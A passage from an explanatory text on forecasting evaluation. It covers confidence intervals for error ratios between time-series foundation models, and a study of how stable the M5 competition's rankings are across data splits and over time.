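| Chronos-2 | 1.013 | 0.987–1.041 | 1.014 | 0.997–1.032 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.003 | 0.977–1.032 | 1.004 | 0.987–1.021 |
| Timer-S1 | 1.020 | 0.982–1.062 | 0.956 | 0.916–0.990 |

Five of the six intervals include 1, so those results are compatible with either model being better. The exception is the comparison with Timer-S1 on TIME, where the new model's error is 4.4% lower. On GIFT-Eval, Timer-S1 scored slightly better.

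A smaller difference can be easier to detect if two models make similar errors. Wen and colleagues trained a second version of their model on more data, and its MASE on TIME is only 1.4% lower than the first version's. The interval for the ratio of the two scores runs from 0.975 to 0.995, entirely below 1, so the improvement is significant. Because the two versions tend to do well and badly on the same tasks, the ratio of their scores varies less between draws than it would for two unrelated models.

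The intervals may still be too narrow, because some of the 55 groups contain the same data at different frequencies, which Sikder and Pillutla count as one data set. Wen and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons. They also trained each version once, so the intervals leave out random variation between training runs.

### How stable the M5 ranking is

A benchmark is most useful if its ranking would also hold on similar data. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, tested this by randomly splitting M5's product series into two halves of 15,245. They ranked the competition's entries on each half, correlated the two rankings, and averaged the correlation over 76 splits.

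M5 scored forecasts at 12 levels, from single products in one store up to total sales. Its official measure was an RMSSE weighted by the value of sales, with each level counting equally. Total sales therefore had as much weight as all 30,490 product series together. The other measures in the table give equal weight first to each level, then to each series.

| Measure | Five best entries, levels weighted equally | Fifty best entries, levels weighted equally | Five best entries, series weighted equally |
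|---|---|---|---|
| sMAPE | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| MASE | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| RMSSE | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Official M5 measure | 0.29 | 0.56 | – |

Under the official measure, the order of the top five entries on one half of the data poorly predicted their order on the other, even though each half had more than 15,000 product series. The order is unstable mainly because a few series have a large influence at the higher levels of aggregation. On single products alone, the correlation between the halves for the fifty best entries was 0.93 with the official measure, 0.99 with MASE and 1.00 with sMAPE.

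A stable measure can still be a bad one. The researchers point out that ranking methods alphabetically would be perfectly stable too. They also multiplied each entry's forecasts by whatever constant gave the best score. For sMAPE on single products, that constant was zero for every entry, which means forecasting no sales at all.

Weighting every series equally makes the ranking stable but almost removes the influence of total sales, which may matter most to the business. However, when the researchers combined only the top and bottom levels of the official measure, giving total sales 5% of the weight hardly reduced stability for the fifty best entries. At that weight, total sales would still count about 1,500 times as much as an average product series.

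Rankings were much less stable over time. Hewamalage and colleagues split the 28-day test period in half and compared how the fifty best entries ranked in the first 14 days and the last 14. With all levels included, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.10 for sMAPE, 0.08 for MASE and −0.14 for the official measure. On single products, the correlations were 0.83, 0.91 and 0.74. The second half also requires forecasts further ahead, so some methods may be better at short horizons than long ones. The researchers still expect M5's broad findings to hold, such as the strength of models based on decision trees, but consider conclusions from the exact order of the entries less reliable.
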